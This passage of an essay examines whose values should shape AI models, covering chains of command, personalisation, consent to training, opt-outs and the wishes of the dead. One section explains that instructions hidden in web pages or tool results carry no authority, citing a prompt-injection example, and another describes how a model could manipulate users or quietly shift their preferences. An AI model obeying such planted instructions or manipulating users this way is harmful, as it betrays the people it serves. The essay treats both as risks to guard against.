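A better argument is that someone should repay the writers because their letters may help a model understand people in general, including those who wrote nothing. But any such debt seems to belong to the company that profits from the model, which can offer money, credit or free access. The company would also owe the hotel reviewer something, since her text was useful too. Giving the writers more influence over shared decisions would instead settle the company's debt by reducing the other residents' say.

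### Whose instructions count

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic separates people whose instructions count from people whose interests count. The first group, called principals, consists of Anthropic, operators (businesses and individuals who build products on Claude) and users. Anthropic wants Claude to trust them in roughly that order, though users have some protections that operators can't remove. Whether someone is an operator or a user depends on their role in the conversation, so being a well-known essayist makes no difference.

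A letter that Claude finds through a search doesn't come from a principal. Anthropic classes search results and shared documents as "conversational inputs", and wants Claude to treat any instructions in them "as information rather than as commands". If a user shares an email containing instructions, Claude should take their presence into account but decide what to do based on its principals' guidance. Claude should still care about the wellbeing of people who aren't principals. When it negotiates for a user, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

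OpenAI uses a more formal ranking. The October 2025 version of its Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) ranks instructions by level of authority, from highest to lowest: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Below these is "No Authority", which covers quoted text, search and other tool results, and the model's own earlier messages. The model should ignore instructions in such text unless a higher-level instruction gives them authority. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe a small exception that lets models treat a relevant tool result as having implicit authority if this fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects.

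OpenAI has revised its Model Spec several times since, including a reorganisation on 29 October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the reorganised text with an earlier version and found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged.

| Text the model is given | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| A user's own request | An instruction, within limits set by Anthropic and the operator | An instruction, below root, system and developer level |
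| Instructions in a stranger's letter found by search | Information | No authority by default |
| A quoted letter that the user asks the model to follow | The user's request can give it force | The user's request can give it authority |

The two companies differ mainly in how much they leave to the model's judgment. Anthropic asks Claude to consider where a text came from and how reliable it is, while OpenAI starts by assigning the text a rank. Under OpenAI's system, the form of a user's message matters slightly. If a woman types her wishes to her own assistant as plain text, they are user-level instructions, but if she quotes a letter containing the same wishes, they have no authority until she asks the model to follow them. If she later asks for something different, that request replaces the earlier one.

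Suppose a woman publishes a letter to AI models saying that carers should always tell her father the truth about a diagnosis. A care company provides him with an assistant built on Claude, which finds the letter, but he tells the assistant that he doesn't want to know. He is a user, and Anthropic wants Claude to respect a user's right to decide matters within his own life. His daughter is neither the operator nor a user here. Her letter might help the assistant understand the family, but writing it doesn't give her the power to overrule him.

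These rules are partly a security measure. OpenAI gives the example of a model that wrongly follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. If addressing a model gave the writer authority over it, anyone with a web page could give orders to other people's assistants. A fair-minded council would want much the same rule even if no one ever attacked its systems, because it would not want residents to have that power over each other's assistants.

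A letter without authority can still be useful. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to handle situations their instructions don't cover. Text that no one has given any authority can also affect a model through pretraining. And models don't always follow the rules. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

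### A say over one's own assistant

Many disagreements about how an assistant should behave don't need the same answer for everyone. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that current training serves an "average user" who represents no real person particularly well. Pooled ratings favour the majority's answer, so someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets an assistant that is wrong for her on all three.

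Her approach could largely end the town's dispute about advice. Any single setting suits at most 695 of the 1,000 residents. If the assistant instead guessed each resident's preference from one trace, and was right 73 per cent of the time as in the earlier calculation, it would suit about 730. If everyone wrote a careful statement, and the assistant was right 95 per cent of the time, it would suit about 950. A resident who writes therefore gets an assistant that fits her better, and her neighbours lose nothing. A simple switch in the settings would probably do better still, and it would also help people who would never write a letter.

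Gârbacea claims that personalisation can improve service for people with unusual preferences without making it worse for anyone else. This is plausible for style, and she cites gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised language models. But LaMP's tasks include writing headlines and email subject lines, so the gains are weak evidence about personalising a model's values. The claim also fails when one person's setting affects others. The block of flats has one night-time temperature, so cooling it for one resident makes it worse for a neighbour who wants it warm.

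She deals with this by dividing a model's behaviour according to whom it affects:

| Behaviour | Gârbacea's rule | What a user's letter could settle |
|---|---|---|
| Style, length, format, level of expertise | Personalise | How her own assistant writes to her |
| Value-laden or sensitive topics | Personalise with safeguards, such as letting users see and correct what the model has learned | How her own assistant handles them, within common limits |
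| Factual accuracy, safety-critical information, harm to other people | Keep the same for everyone | Nothing by itself |

Someone still has to set the common limits and choose the default for people who have never changed a setting. Gârbacea suggests doing this through open deliberation and procedures that people can challenge, much as legal systems make rules for people whose values differ. This again raises the question of how much each person should count, though for fewer decisions.

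A person's explicit statement to her own assistant can deserve to prevail even when her behaviour is better evidence of what she wants. Gârbacea wants preferences that users enter themselves to take precedence over inferred ones. According to KIberblick's summary, the October 2026 Model Spec has a similar rule that a preference inferred from context must never override an explicit instruction at the same level or above. If the man who regrets his nightly dessert tells his assistant to stop ordering it, the assistant should stop, even if his orders on two hundred evenings suggest that he'll want one tonight. He gets to decide because it is his dinner, and he would have the same right if he had never written anything for AI before.

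An explicit request, unlike a trace, can also justify an answer that argues from a particular perspective. Users can ask OpenAI's models for such an answer, but Newsroom America reports that a model should not infer this preference merely from what it thinks they want to hear. A conservative can get conservative arguments by asking for them, but should otherwise get an objective answer. This distinction protects people from the filter bubbles that Gârbacea worries about, in which an assistant repeats their existing beliefs back to them.

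Gârbacea's other worries apply especially to people who write long letters. A model with information about someone's values, biases and emotional weaknesses can choose the arguments most likely to persuade them. It might also slowly shift their preferences towards whatever is profitable and then serve the new preferences as if the person had always held them, which Gârbacea calls preference laundering. A letter written before this began could help reveal the change, because the user could compare it with what they say they want now.

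The opposite danger is that an assistant that follows what a person wrote about herself will keep her from changing. Gârbacea calls this value lock-in. A system that satisfies people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to reconsider. If a woman wrote at 25 that she dislikes poetry, the assistant might never show her a poem again. But using the same defaults for everyone also carries risks. Gârbacea cites a study in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70 per cent more essays that stayed neutral on a contested question.

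An assistant could try to avoid both dangers by working out what its user would want after more thought, but OpenAI's new Model Spec limits this. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, a user is about to send an angry email she may later regret. The model can point this out and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. The same caution should apply to a long letter, because a model could use it to construct a very convincing account of what its writer "really" wants.

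### Tastes that belong to each person

In his Astral Codex Ten post, Scott Alexander doubts that he should shift the models everyone else uses towards values that a liberal order leaves to each person. He asks, for example, whether he can stop people in the future from writing bad poetry if they want to. His taste might be excellent, but the poems are theirs, and a superintelligence might not find any objective basis for his taste.

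In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin made a related distinction between personal preferences, which are about what one has or does oneself, and external preferences, which are about what other people have or do. He objected to counting external preferences because a person's share would then depend partly on how much others approved of her way of life. Suppose 100 residents want help with their poems and 150 others, who will never read them, want the assistant to refuse. Refusal wins 150 to 100 if all preferences count equally, but helping wins 100 to 0 if only personal preferences count.

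Writing for AI makes this problem worse when its author tries to shape every model. An author who describes how she would like her own assistant to talk to her is expressing a personal preference, but her preference becomes mostly external when she describes how all assistants should talk to everyone. The more successful that essay is, the more she decides for people who never read it. So the writers who most want to influence models in general may be making the kind of claim that deserves the least weight.

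Alexander isn't sure that this settles everything, and wonders whether he should vote no if everyone in the year 3000 wants to abolish love. His vote would be an imposition if they had all chosen this freely, and if someone had forced or deceived them, the basic rules of freedom and fairness should already forbid it. He asks whether things could get that far without a fault in those rules, such as a form of utilitarianism that prefers wireheading (producing pleasure by stimulating the brain directly) to a richer life. But even a free and unanimous choice to abolish love would affect children who had no part in it, so it isn't purely a matter of taste. Some choices about upbringing, and about what kinds of people will exist, have to be shared.

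People also disagree about what counts as taste. A writer who thinks it is wrong to eat animals sees the animals as victims, so she doesn't consider her view a matter of taste. Gârbacea's rule that personalisation must not harm third parties leads to the same dispute, because somebody first has to decide which beings count as third parties. A liberal framework can't treat that decision as a private matter for each user.

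A writer who believes that others are being harmed has a legitimate interest in what every model does. She can argue her case, and a good argument may persuade people or models regardless of who wrote it. But if the developer puts the question to a vote, the strength of her conviction is a poor reason to give her more than one vote, because someone who disagrees may be just as sure and have had no time to write.

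## Consent to being learned from

Someone who publishes a letter to future models has agreed that they may learn from it. Most people whose words reach a model never agreed to that, and some have refused. People fall into four cases, which determine what a developer may fairly use and how good the resulting evidence is.

| Person | What a developer may fairly use | The resulting evidence |
|---|---|---|
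| Wrote for AI | Her text, for the purpose she wrote it | Often strong on the subjects she covered |
| Published without thinking of AI | Her text, for uses that fit the setting she wrote in | Plentiful, but partly off limits |
| Refused | Surveys she chooses to answer, and averages for people like her | Weak wherever she differs from those people |
| Published nothing | The same surveys and averages | Weak in the same way |

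This is a moral standard, and the law is less strict in places. The table leaves out aggregation weight because agreeing to a use of one's text isn't obviously a reason to count for more. Refusal and silence look identical in the training data, since neither leaves any text. But a developer who guesses the wishes of a named person who refused is going against that person's request, whereas someone who has published nothing has never been asked.

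### What a deliberate writer agrees to

A developer could use one letter in at least four ways:

- to learn her values, by estimating what she or people in general want
- to imitate her style
- to simulate her, by answering questions as she would
- to profile her, by working out things she never stated, such as her health, and using them in decisions about her

People who write for AI in the hope of being understood consent to the first use, but hardly to the others. Someone who wants models to treat old people kindly has not agreed to let an advertiser write in her voice or an insurer guess at her family's illnesses.

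Gwern accepts much more exposure than most people would. He reports that models can identify his anonymous comments and imitate his style, and that they contain a "Gwern" character who acts as a mentor. He thinks accepting this is better than erasing himself from future models. He also knows the risks, which many writers don't. For example, a signed letter gives a model a sample of its author's prose, which the model might use to recognise posts she made anonymously years earlier.

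The uses can also conflict. In The American Scholar, Kagan-Kans describes Gwern's suggestion that people write for the persona they would like to become, so that a future simulation starts from an improved version of them. Such writing could be useful for instructing the simulation even if it is rather poor evidence of what the writer is like now.

During pretraining, a model that learns to predict the letter picks up its opinions and phrasing together, so the developer can respect the limits of her consent only by restricting what the finished model does.

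### Relatives and friends in the letter

A woman who writes about caring for her parents may mention her father's dementia, but she can't consent for him. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, published in draft in July 2026 by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explains that European law prohibits processing information about health, political opinions or sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. One exception covers information that people have manifestly made public about themselves. It may well cover the woman's political opinions, but not her father's diagnosis, since he didn't make it public himself.

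Changing her father's name doesn't help much if she signs her own. She could ask him while he can answer, or leave out the story and state the policy. "Tell a parent the truth about a diagnosis if he asks" gives a model her view without revealing anything about him.

If she adds that he would rather stay at home, her report is second-hand evidence of his wishes, and she has her own interest in where he lives. He still has one vote in any joint decision, and she can't cast it for him.

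### Information and the setting it came from

Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, has developed a theory of privacy that suits incidental traces better than a simple test of consent. On this theory, called contextual integrity, information carries the norms of the setting where people shared it. As Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, explains, privacy doesn't mean keeping information secret. It means that information flows in ways that fit those norms. A full description of a flow has five parts, and a change in any of them can break a norm:

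| Part | The hotel review as posted | A use that breaks the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | The guest | The guest |
| Sender | The guest | A company that collects reviews |
| Recipient | Other travellers | An insurer |
| Type of information | The hotel is noisy | The guest probably sleeps badly |
| Transmission principle | Posted freely to help people choose | Sold without her knowledge |

The transmission principle is the condition under which information passes from one party to another, such as consent, confidence, purchase or legal duty. A chatbot that uses a review to warn a traveller about noise changes little that matters, because the review was written for that purpose.

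Facts that a company infers have their own norms. Nissenbaum discusses the American retailer Target, which used purchase records to identify pregnant customers. She suggests that the norms for pregnancy should also govern the use of records about toiletries and vitamins. Companies tend to assume instead that they can use whatever they infer from records they hold legitimately. By Nissenbaum's reasoning, a developer that infers a guest's religion from her restaurant reviews should handle the result as carefully as if she had confided it.

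The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a sixth part, how the information is used, and she is increasingly persuaded. This matters for letters to models because a developer that learns a writer's values and one that profiles the writer could match on all five existing parts and differ only in how they use the information.

When old norms don't settle whether a new practice is acceptable, Nissenbaum looks at whose interests it affects, which ethical and political values are at stake, and what the setting is for. Learning from a million reviews that most guests want quiet rooms is easy to justify on these grounds. A forum for people caring for dying parents is a harder case. Its posts may be some of the best evidence of how an AI should treat old people, but members write candidly because they expect only other carers to read them. If they found out that models were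 learning from the forum, many would hold back, and the forum would stop helping them. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about patients, who may lie to their doctors if they worry about where their records will end up.

This conflicts with the earlier case for traces. A trace is trustworthy partly because its author wasn't trying to influence a model, but using it is questionable because the author didn't know a model would read it. Telling everyone that models are reading would fix that lack of awareness, but it would also let people write to influence them. The EDPB also warns of a chilling effect, in which people censor themselves. A developer could avoid some of these problems by asking permission to use posts people have already written. Those posts would still be unguarded, although the people who agreed might differ from those who refused.

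### How many sites refuse

Website owners usually refuse consent through robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay away from some or all pages. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) documented the first wave of refusals. About 1 per cent of the sites in its sample shut out AI crawlers completely in mid-2023, and 5 to 7 per cent did a year later, according to 404 Media's *The Backlash Against AI Scraping Is Real and Measurable*. Among the most actively maintained sources, the figure was 28 per cent.

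Newer counts appear in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), *AI preferences and opt-out signals* (IPTC, a news industry standards body), and *AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026). The three sources cover very different sites.

| Count | Sites | Share that refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | The million most visited | 10.6% block OpenAI's training crawler |
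| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | The thousand most visited | 25.2% block it |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025 | 3,668 news outlets | 34.2% block it |
| IPTC, 2026 | Sites the body checks | 41.3% block Common Crawl |
| Mehri and colleagues, October 2026 | 569 start-ups | 3.2% block at least one training crawler |

Start-ups want people to find them, so they have little reason to refuse. (Mehri and colleagues run a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers.)

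Refusals also change the mix of sources left in a dataset. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that 58 per cent of politically neutral news outlets blocked OpenAI's crawler, compared with 4.1 per cent of right-leaning ones. If a dataset started with 100 outlets of each kind, 42 neutral and 96 right-leaning ones would remain, and the neutral share would fall from 50 to 30 per cent.

These figures measure the choices of site owners, who may not share the wishes of the people writing on their sites. If a woman posts her letter on a platform that blocks crawlers, it won't be collected for training even though she agreed to that use. A forum member who objects to training can't block the crawlers from the forum.

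A site's refusal also doesn't guarantee that models won't learn from its text. In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues found that FineWeb, a widely used training dataset, contains text from sites that restrict AI training, and that models could reproduce sentences from some sites that disallow AI crawlers. The models may have learned these sentences before the sites refused, or from copies elsewhere, so this doesn't prove that a crawler ignored a request. But in either case, the models learned text that the site owner wanted left out.

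### Objecting under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for using personal data. AI developers mostly rely on "legitimate interest", which requires a lawful purpose and a real need for the data. The interests of the people concerned must also not outweigh the developer's. The European Data Protection Board's draft guidance accepts that developers can rarely get consent from everyone whose pages they scrape. It also states that people do not give consent by posting something publicly or by not having a robots.txt file.

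People's reasonable expectations affect the balance. They can expect scraping if they post on an open platform that warns its users about it, but not if the platform blocks crawlers and forbids AI training. A person who addresses her text to models clearly expects them to read it, but she doesn't necessarily expect every use they might make of it.

Under Article 21 of the GDPR, people can object to such processing for reasons specific to their situation, and a company must then stop unless it has compelling reasons to continue. The EDPB suggests that developers go further by letting people object in advance, without giving reasons, and by keeping opt-out lists. Meta already offers users and non-users an unconditional opt-out from AI training, according to *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data*.

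These rules may soon change. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states backed a new article that would explicitly let companies rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI, without asking for consent. They had opposed such a clause in April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the new text keeps the balancing of interests and the right to object. The Vienna-based privacy group noyb objects in its October statement *AI* that companies' interests would in practice prevail automatically, even over people who were never their customers and even for text that is decades old. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and must then negotiate with the member states before the article can become law.

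### Changing one's mind after training

How far a writer can withdraw consent depends on how her letter reached the model. If an assistant looks up the letter each time it needs it, deleting the letter stops the assistant from using it. If the letter is in a training dataset, removing it protects her only from models trained later. Old copies also remain in datasets after websites block further collection. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of educational web pages, and found that over 20 per cent of the text collected before 2024 came from pages that websites now block Common Crawl from collecting.

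Once a developer has trained a model on the letter, they cannot easily remove it. The EDPB recommends filtering the model's output, and considering "unlearning" techniques if they become able to guarantee deletion. Its guidance draws partly on a court ruling about search engines, which can check and remove a result when someone complains. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) makes the obvious objection that a trained model has no equivalent of removing one link.

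A filter can stop a model from quoting the letter or impersonating its author, but it can't undo any effect the letter had on how the model treats everyone else. That effect is almost certainly tiny for a single writer, so a filter probably prevents what she has most reason to mind.

A developer that invites people to write could avoid the problem by keeping their letters in a store that models search but never train on. Each letter could carry its own permissions, such as "learn from this but don't imitate me", and its writer could delete or replace it at any time. After a writer dies, her consent stays as she left it. The letters would have no direct effect on a model's general defaults, but a developer can set those from surveys.

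### Privacy and representation

A private person who refuses to be learned from seems to lose either way. If her refusal removes all trace of her values, models will serve people who are less private. If a developer infers her values anyway, her refusal seems to have achieved nothing.

In the town of 1,000 described earlier, 500 people want an assistant that remembers everything and 500 object. Suppose everyone has posted something that reveals their view, but 300 of the objectors and 50 of the supporters refuse to let models learn from it. Of the remaining 650 people, 450 are in favour and 200 are against. A developer that looked only at them would find 69 per cent support, although the town is evenly divided.

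Group-level estimates offer a partial way out. When everyone has the same aggregation weight, a developer can add up the wishes of the 350 refusers without knowing what any one of them wants. It needs only their number and their average. With +1 for a wish in favour and −1 for a wish against, the town's total is

(450 − 200) + 350 × (average wish of the refusers)

The refusers' true average is (50 − 300) ÷ 350 = −0.71, which brings the total to zero, the correct answer for an even split. That average is hard to find. Weighting by age and income would fail here, as it did when the town's letters were the only evidence.

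An anonymous survey can supply the missing average, and it can protect people even from whoever runs it. One method, which goes back to the statistician Stanley Warner in 1965, has each person toss a coin in private. On heads she answers truthfully. On tails she tosses again, and says yes for heads and no for tails. If p is the true share in favour, then

expected share of yes answers = ½ × p + ¼

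Among the refusers, p is 50 ÷ 350, or 14 per cent, so about 32 per cent will answer yes. The developer subtracts 25 percentage points and doubles the result to recover the 14 per cent. The developer learns little from any single yes, because one in four people who are against will also answer yes. The coins add noise, but if all 350 took part, the estimate would normally fall within about nine percentage points of the truth, or about three points for the town as a whole. The views of anyone who refuses even this survey remain unknown, so the developer should report a range.

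People could also make separate choices about their text and their preferences. A form could ask "May we learn from what you have written?" and then "Do you want us to count your wishes?" Many private people would answer no to the first and yes to the second. Current controls don't allow this, because robots.txt has no setting for counting people's wishes without learning from their text. Several AI companies do use separate crawlers for training and search, so a site can block one and allow the other, but Mehri and colleagues found only 15 of the 569 start-ups doing so.

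Someone who answers no to both questions has abstained, and a developer can leave her out of the count while still protecting her from harm. A developer shouldn't treat someone who refuses only the use of her text as having abstained.

Even with these methods, a model will know less about how a person who refuses differs from others, so it will serve her less well where she is unusual. But she keeps her share in joint decisions, and refusing still protects her, because an average can't be used to quote her, copy her style or unmask her anonymous posts. The EDPB notes that models may infer facts about a person partly from information about other people, so protection from crawling isn't enough. A developer that takes refusal seriously would also have to stop its models from producing profiles of people who refused.

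### Whether volunteers have taken on a role

On one view, consent decides what a developer may use but doesn't affect how much anyone's values count. A possible reply is that volunteers, besides giving permission, have accepted exposure they may never be able to reverse, stand by what they wrote, and have agreed that models may act on it. People who take on a public role often get powers that others lack, such as a town councillor's vote on the budget.

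A councillor volunteers to stand for office, but she gets her vote on the council by being elected, and nobody has elected the people who write for AI. A writer who consents gives up only her own objection to the use of her words. Her neighbours still have their own reasons to object if her wishes count for more than theirs.

Giving extra weight to people who consent would also put private people at a disadvantage. In the earlier version of the town's dispute about memory, 40 people who wanted an assistant that remembers everything published letters, as did 10 who didn't. If each letter-writer counted twice, the evenly divided town would favour that assistant by 540 to 510. If each counted ten times, the result would be 860 to 590. Some people also can't safely volunteer. A gay man in a country that prosecutes homosexuality may have clear views on how an AI should treat people like him, but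 publishing them could put him at risk of prosecution.

People who refuse still benefit from models that learned from everyone else, which may seem unfair. In medicine, a patient who declines to join a drug trial can likewise take the drug once it is approved.

Volunteers can by themselves take on a role closer to that of a witness. A developer may ask them follow-up questions, show them drafts of a policy and quote their reasons, none of which it could fairly do with a stranger who had only posted hotel reviews. This may well give volunteers more influence than their neighbours, but they would have it because they told the developer something useful, which other people can check and dispute.

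## The wishes of the dead

A letter to future models can keep influencing them long after its writer has died. Developers don't remove dead authors' writing from training data, so by default those authors have whatever influence their surviving work gives them. It is less clear whether they should have any. Philosophers disagree about whether a posthumous preference, a wish held in life about what happens after one's death, still gives anyone a reason to act once the person is gone.

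### Whether things can go badly for the dead

Suppose Zed wants to be cremated, but his relatives bury him instead. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) uses this case to show that whether the burial is bad for Zed depends on what makes a life go well. If only pleasure and pain matter, the burial can't be bad for him, because he feels nothing. If it is bad for people not to get what they want, the burial is bad for him even though he never learns of it.

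David Boonin defends the second view in *Dead Wrong* (2019). His opening example, according to Timmerman (2022), in *David Boonin*, is the painter Clyfford Still, who worked most of his life to ensure that one museum would hold all his art or, failing that, that the public would never see it. He got his wish about thirty years after his death. Boonin thinks that splitting up the roughly 2,400 works would have harmed him, and argues for this in three steps:

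1. Carol has agreed to be faithful to Bob but secretly cheats on him. He never finds out, and his experience is exactly as it would have been. His life has still gone worse, so people can suffer harm that they never feel.
2. The best explanation is that frustrating a person's desire harms him.
3. People have desires about what happens after they die, and other people can frustrate those desires after they die.

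Chan (2023) notes in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong* that readers who reject one of these steps may still reach a similar conclusion. For example, someone who thinks Carol wrongs Bob just by breaking her promise also has a reason to keep promises to the dead.

Ernest Partridge and Joan Callahan, writing in the 1980s, deny that anyone can harm the dead. Their main objection, which goes back to Epicurus, is that harm needs a victim and after death there is nobody left to be one. Partridge accepts that a dead man is in the same position as a living man who is slandered far away and never affected by it. He concludes that neither is harmed, since no moment of either life is different.

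Joel Feinberg tried two answers to this objection. In the 1970s he proposed that a person's interests could outlive him and could themselves be harmed. By 1984 he had dropped this idea because it treated each interest as "a little person in its own right", and he came to agree with George Pitcher that the victim was the person who used to be alive. *George Pitcher on the Misfortunes of the Dead* (Hauskeller, 2017) describes Pitcher's main example, the philosopher George Berkeley, whose son William died at 14. If an inherited condition had made this early death certain, Berkeley would have had the misfortune of a son who was going to die young, whether or not he knew it, and even if he had died before William.

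Heathwood thinks this is harmless, though it may sound as if later events change the past. His example is Mia, who announces that today's cigarette is her last. If she smokes again in five years, that makes it false that today's cigarette was her last, but it doesn't cause anything to happen today. In the same way, burying Zed makes it true that the wish he held in life would go unfulfilled.

Hauskeller is not convinced. He argues that if the future is open, it isn't yet true during an author's life that someone will destroy his manuscript. He also thinks that if Pitcher were right, no life would ever be complete. A man whose masterpiece perished would turn out to have had a bad life, then a good one when a copy appeared two hundred years later, then a bad one again when everyone forgot him. Pitcher could reply that only people's knowledge of the life changes. Hauskeller still believes that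 people can wrong the dead, though not harm them. He compares wronging someone to remembering him, which doesn't require him to exist, and harming someone to kicking him, which does.

Another problem, which bears more directly on old letters, is that the dead no longer want anything. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined that his six-year-old son wanted to ride a roller coaster on his own fiftieth birthday. If the son has lost interest by then, his earlier wish gives nobody a reason to put him on one. The past wishes of the dead might seem to give nobody a reason to act either.

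One reply is that the boy wanted the ride only if he would still want it at fifty, whereas nobody puts that condition on a wish about her own funeral. But his old wish would seem not to matter even if he had insisted on the ride regardless of what he wanted later. Another reply is that the boy changed his mind and the dead did not. Heathwood objects that people would also ignore the boy's wish if he had lost it through a blow to the head. Neither reply completely works, though the second seems to me closer to the truth.

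Timmerman expects Boonin's argument to persuade mainly people who already share his intuitions about Bob.

### What the living gain from respecting the dead

Partridge thinks people should honour the wishes of the dead anyway. He gives the example of Alfred Nobel, who left his fortune to fund prizes. If Nobel's family had overturned his will and given the money to hospitals, on the grounds that he was beyond harm, they would have had less reason to expect anyone to honour their own wills. If everyone did this, few people would plan such gifts, and the living would lose both the gifts and the satisfaction of making them.

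The same reasoning applies to letters for AI. If models routinely impersonated dead writers who had asked them not to, living writers would notice and publish less. Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, goes further than Partridge, arguing that the interests of the living fully explain whatever people seem to owe the dead, so the living should prevail whenever the two conflict.

Boonin and Partridge would give different reasons for objecting to a secret breach of a dead person's wishes. Suppose a developer privately simulates a dead woman who had forbidden it, then deletes the results. On Boonin's view, this is bad for her even if no one finds out. On Partridge's view, the objection must rest on the general practice of respecting such wishes, which one secret breach hardly weakens. But neither view suggests that her wish counts for more than the same wish from someone who told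 only her sister.

### Wishes about oneself and wishes about other people

Even people who believe that the dead can be harmed usually limit which wishes count. Derek Parfit imagined meeting a stranger with a disease thought to be fatal, strongly hoping that the stranger would recover, and never seeing him again. If the stranger recovers, that hardly makes Parfit's own life better. Boonin therefore counts only desires about things relevant to a person's own life. A writer's wish about her own unpublished drafts easily meets that condition, but her wish about how strangers should treat their parents may not.

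Heathwood mentions another possible limit, which is to count only a person's aims. Zed's cremation is one of his aims simply because he made his wish known. This limit would help people who write for AI, because publishing a letter could turn a general hope about the world into an aim. Frustrating it would then harm the writer but not a neighbour who silently hoped for the same thing. This is probably the best argument that writing gives someone a claim she would otherwise lack. It is still weak, because the people she wants to influence have claims too, and they have to live with the result.

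Ronald Dworkin's distinction between personal and external preferences helps to explain why. A living person has personal preferences about her own food, work and friends. After her death, she can no longer act on such preferences, and those that remain mostly concern her body, her name, her writings and any imitation of her. Her wishes about how other people should live are all external, and counting them would give her a say in the lives of people she no longer lives among.

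A wish about being simulated is clearly personal. The American Scholar reports that Gwern expects a future AI to recover writers' stable traits from their writing, and that he sees value in a close copy even if it isn't the same consciousness. In his Astral Codex Ten post, Alexander says he doesn't want to be "an ape in some transhuman zoo", and he doubts that a copy would be him, since many people share similar opinions and styles. Models can respect both wishes by simulating Gwern and not Alexander, but they can't satisfy two dead writers who disagree about how every assistant should behave.

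Alexander also asks how far he wants his "dead hand" to reach into his descendants' daily lives. American law gives the dead considerable control over the living. Lam describes bequests that require grandchildren to marry within a religion, and one that required a widow to smoke. But the law is inconsistent about the dead. Smolensky, writing in the *Hofstra Law Review*, points out that they often cannot marry, divorce or vote, while courts usually uphold their wills, burial requests and decisions about organ donation even against the preferences of the living. Burial and organ donation concern the dead person's own body, whereas a bequest that depends on whom a grandchild marries concerns the grandchild's marriage more than the dead person's money.

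### If the dead could vote

Chan mainly criticizes *Dead Wrong* for saying little about how to weigh the dead against the living. In the late 1700s, overflowing cemeteries in Paris were encroaching on the property of the living, so the city moved the bones to an ossuary that tourists now visit. The people whose bones were moved would probably have objected. Boonin suggests comparing the strength of the desires involved, but Chan points out that the dead could still outweigh the living by sheer numbers.

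The dead far outnumber the living. PRB's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* estimates that 117 billion people had been born by 2022, of whom 8 billion were alive and 109 billion were dead, or nearly 14 dead for each living person. Scientific American's *How Many People Have Ever Lived on Earth?* puts the number now alive at 8.2 billion, which brings the ratio closer to 13 to 1. The total number of people ever born is very uncertain. Scientific American gets either 93 billion or more than 140 billion from one set of older data, depending on the method, which would put the ratio between about 10 to 1 and 16 to 1.

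PRB's figures also show roughly when people died, because the deaths in any period equal the births minus the growth in population. A developer could use them to work out what happens if a dead person's vote fades, for example by halving every 50 years:

weight = 2^(−years since death ÷ 50)

The table shows the result of several rules in 2022, assuming that deaths were spread evenly within each period. The last column concerns a change that 60 per cent of the living and 20 per cent of the dead support.

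| Rule for the dead | Their combined votes | Share held by the living | Support for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full vote each, for ever | 109 billion | 7% | 23% |
| One full vote for 100 years after death | 5.1 billion | 61% | 44% |
| A vote that halves every 50 years | 3.6 billion | 69% | 48% |
| A vote that halves every 19 years | 1.5 billion | 85% | 54% |
| No vote | 0 | 100% | 60% |

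If every person, living or dead, had one vote, 54 per cent of the dead could outvote everyone alive. We would also have to guess how most of the dead would vote. Nearly half of all the people ever born were born before the year 1, and very few of them left any writing. PRB estimates that life expectancy at birth was only about 10 years for most of human history, so many of the dead were small children who never had a view on how other people should live.

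Letting the votes of the dead fade over time keeps prehistoric people from outvoting everyone since, but the outcome depends on an arbitrary number. In the table, the change fails if a vote's weight halves every 50 years and passes if it halves every 19. Pitcher's theory gives no reason for fading either. If the victim of a broken promise is the person who was once alive, the wrong is as serious after 300 years as after three. A better reason is that old opinions gradually stop fitting present conditions, but that is a reason to trust them less as guidance, and some go out of date much faster than others.

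The figure of 19 years comes from Thomas Jefferson. According to Coursera's course on him, he calculated in 1789 that a generation lasts about 19 years and proposed that Americans rewrite all their laws, even their constitutions, that often. He believed that the earth belongs to the living. Monticello's *Generational Debt* adds that, in his view, a dead person's property reverts to society unless society has made laws about inheritance. James Madison thought the proposal impractical. The Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living* summarises his reply that the living owe a debt when they benefit from improvements the dead made. But people can repay a debt to earlier writers by reading them carefully and crediting them, without letting them decide anything.

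G. K. Chesterton took the opposite side in *Orthodoxy* (1908), where he called tradition "the democracy of the dead" and objected to disqualifying people by the accident of their death. His argument works better for customs than for letters. Each generation that kept a centuries-old custom supported it and could have changed it, but one woman's essay has not been tested in this way.

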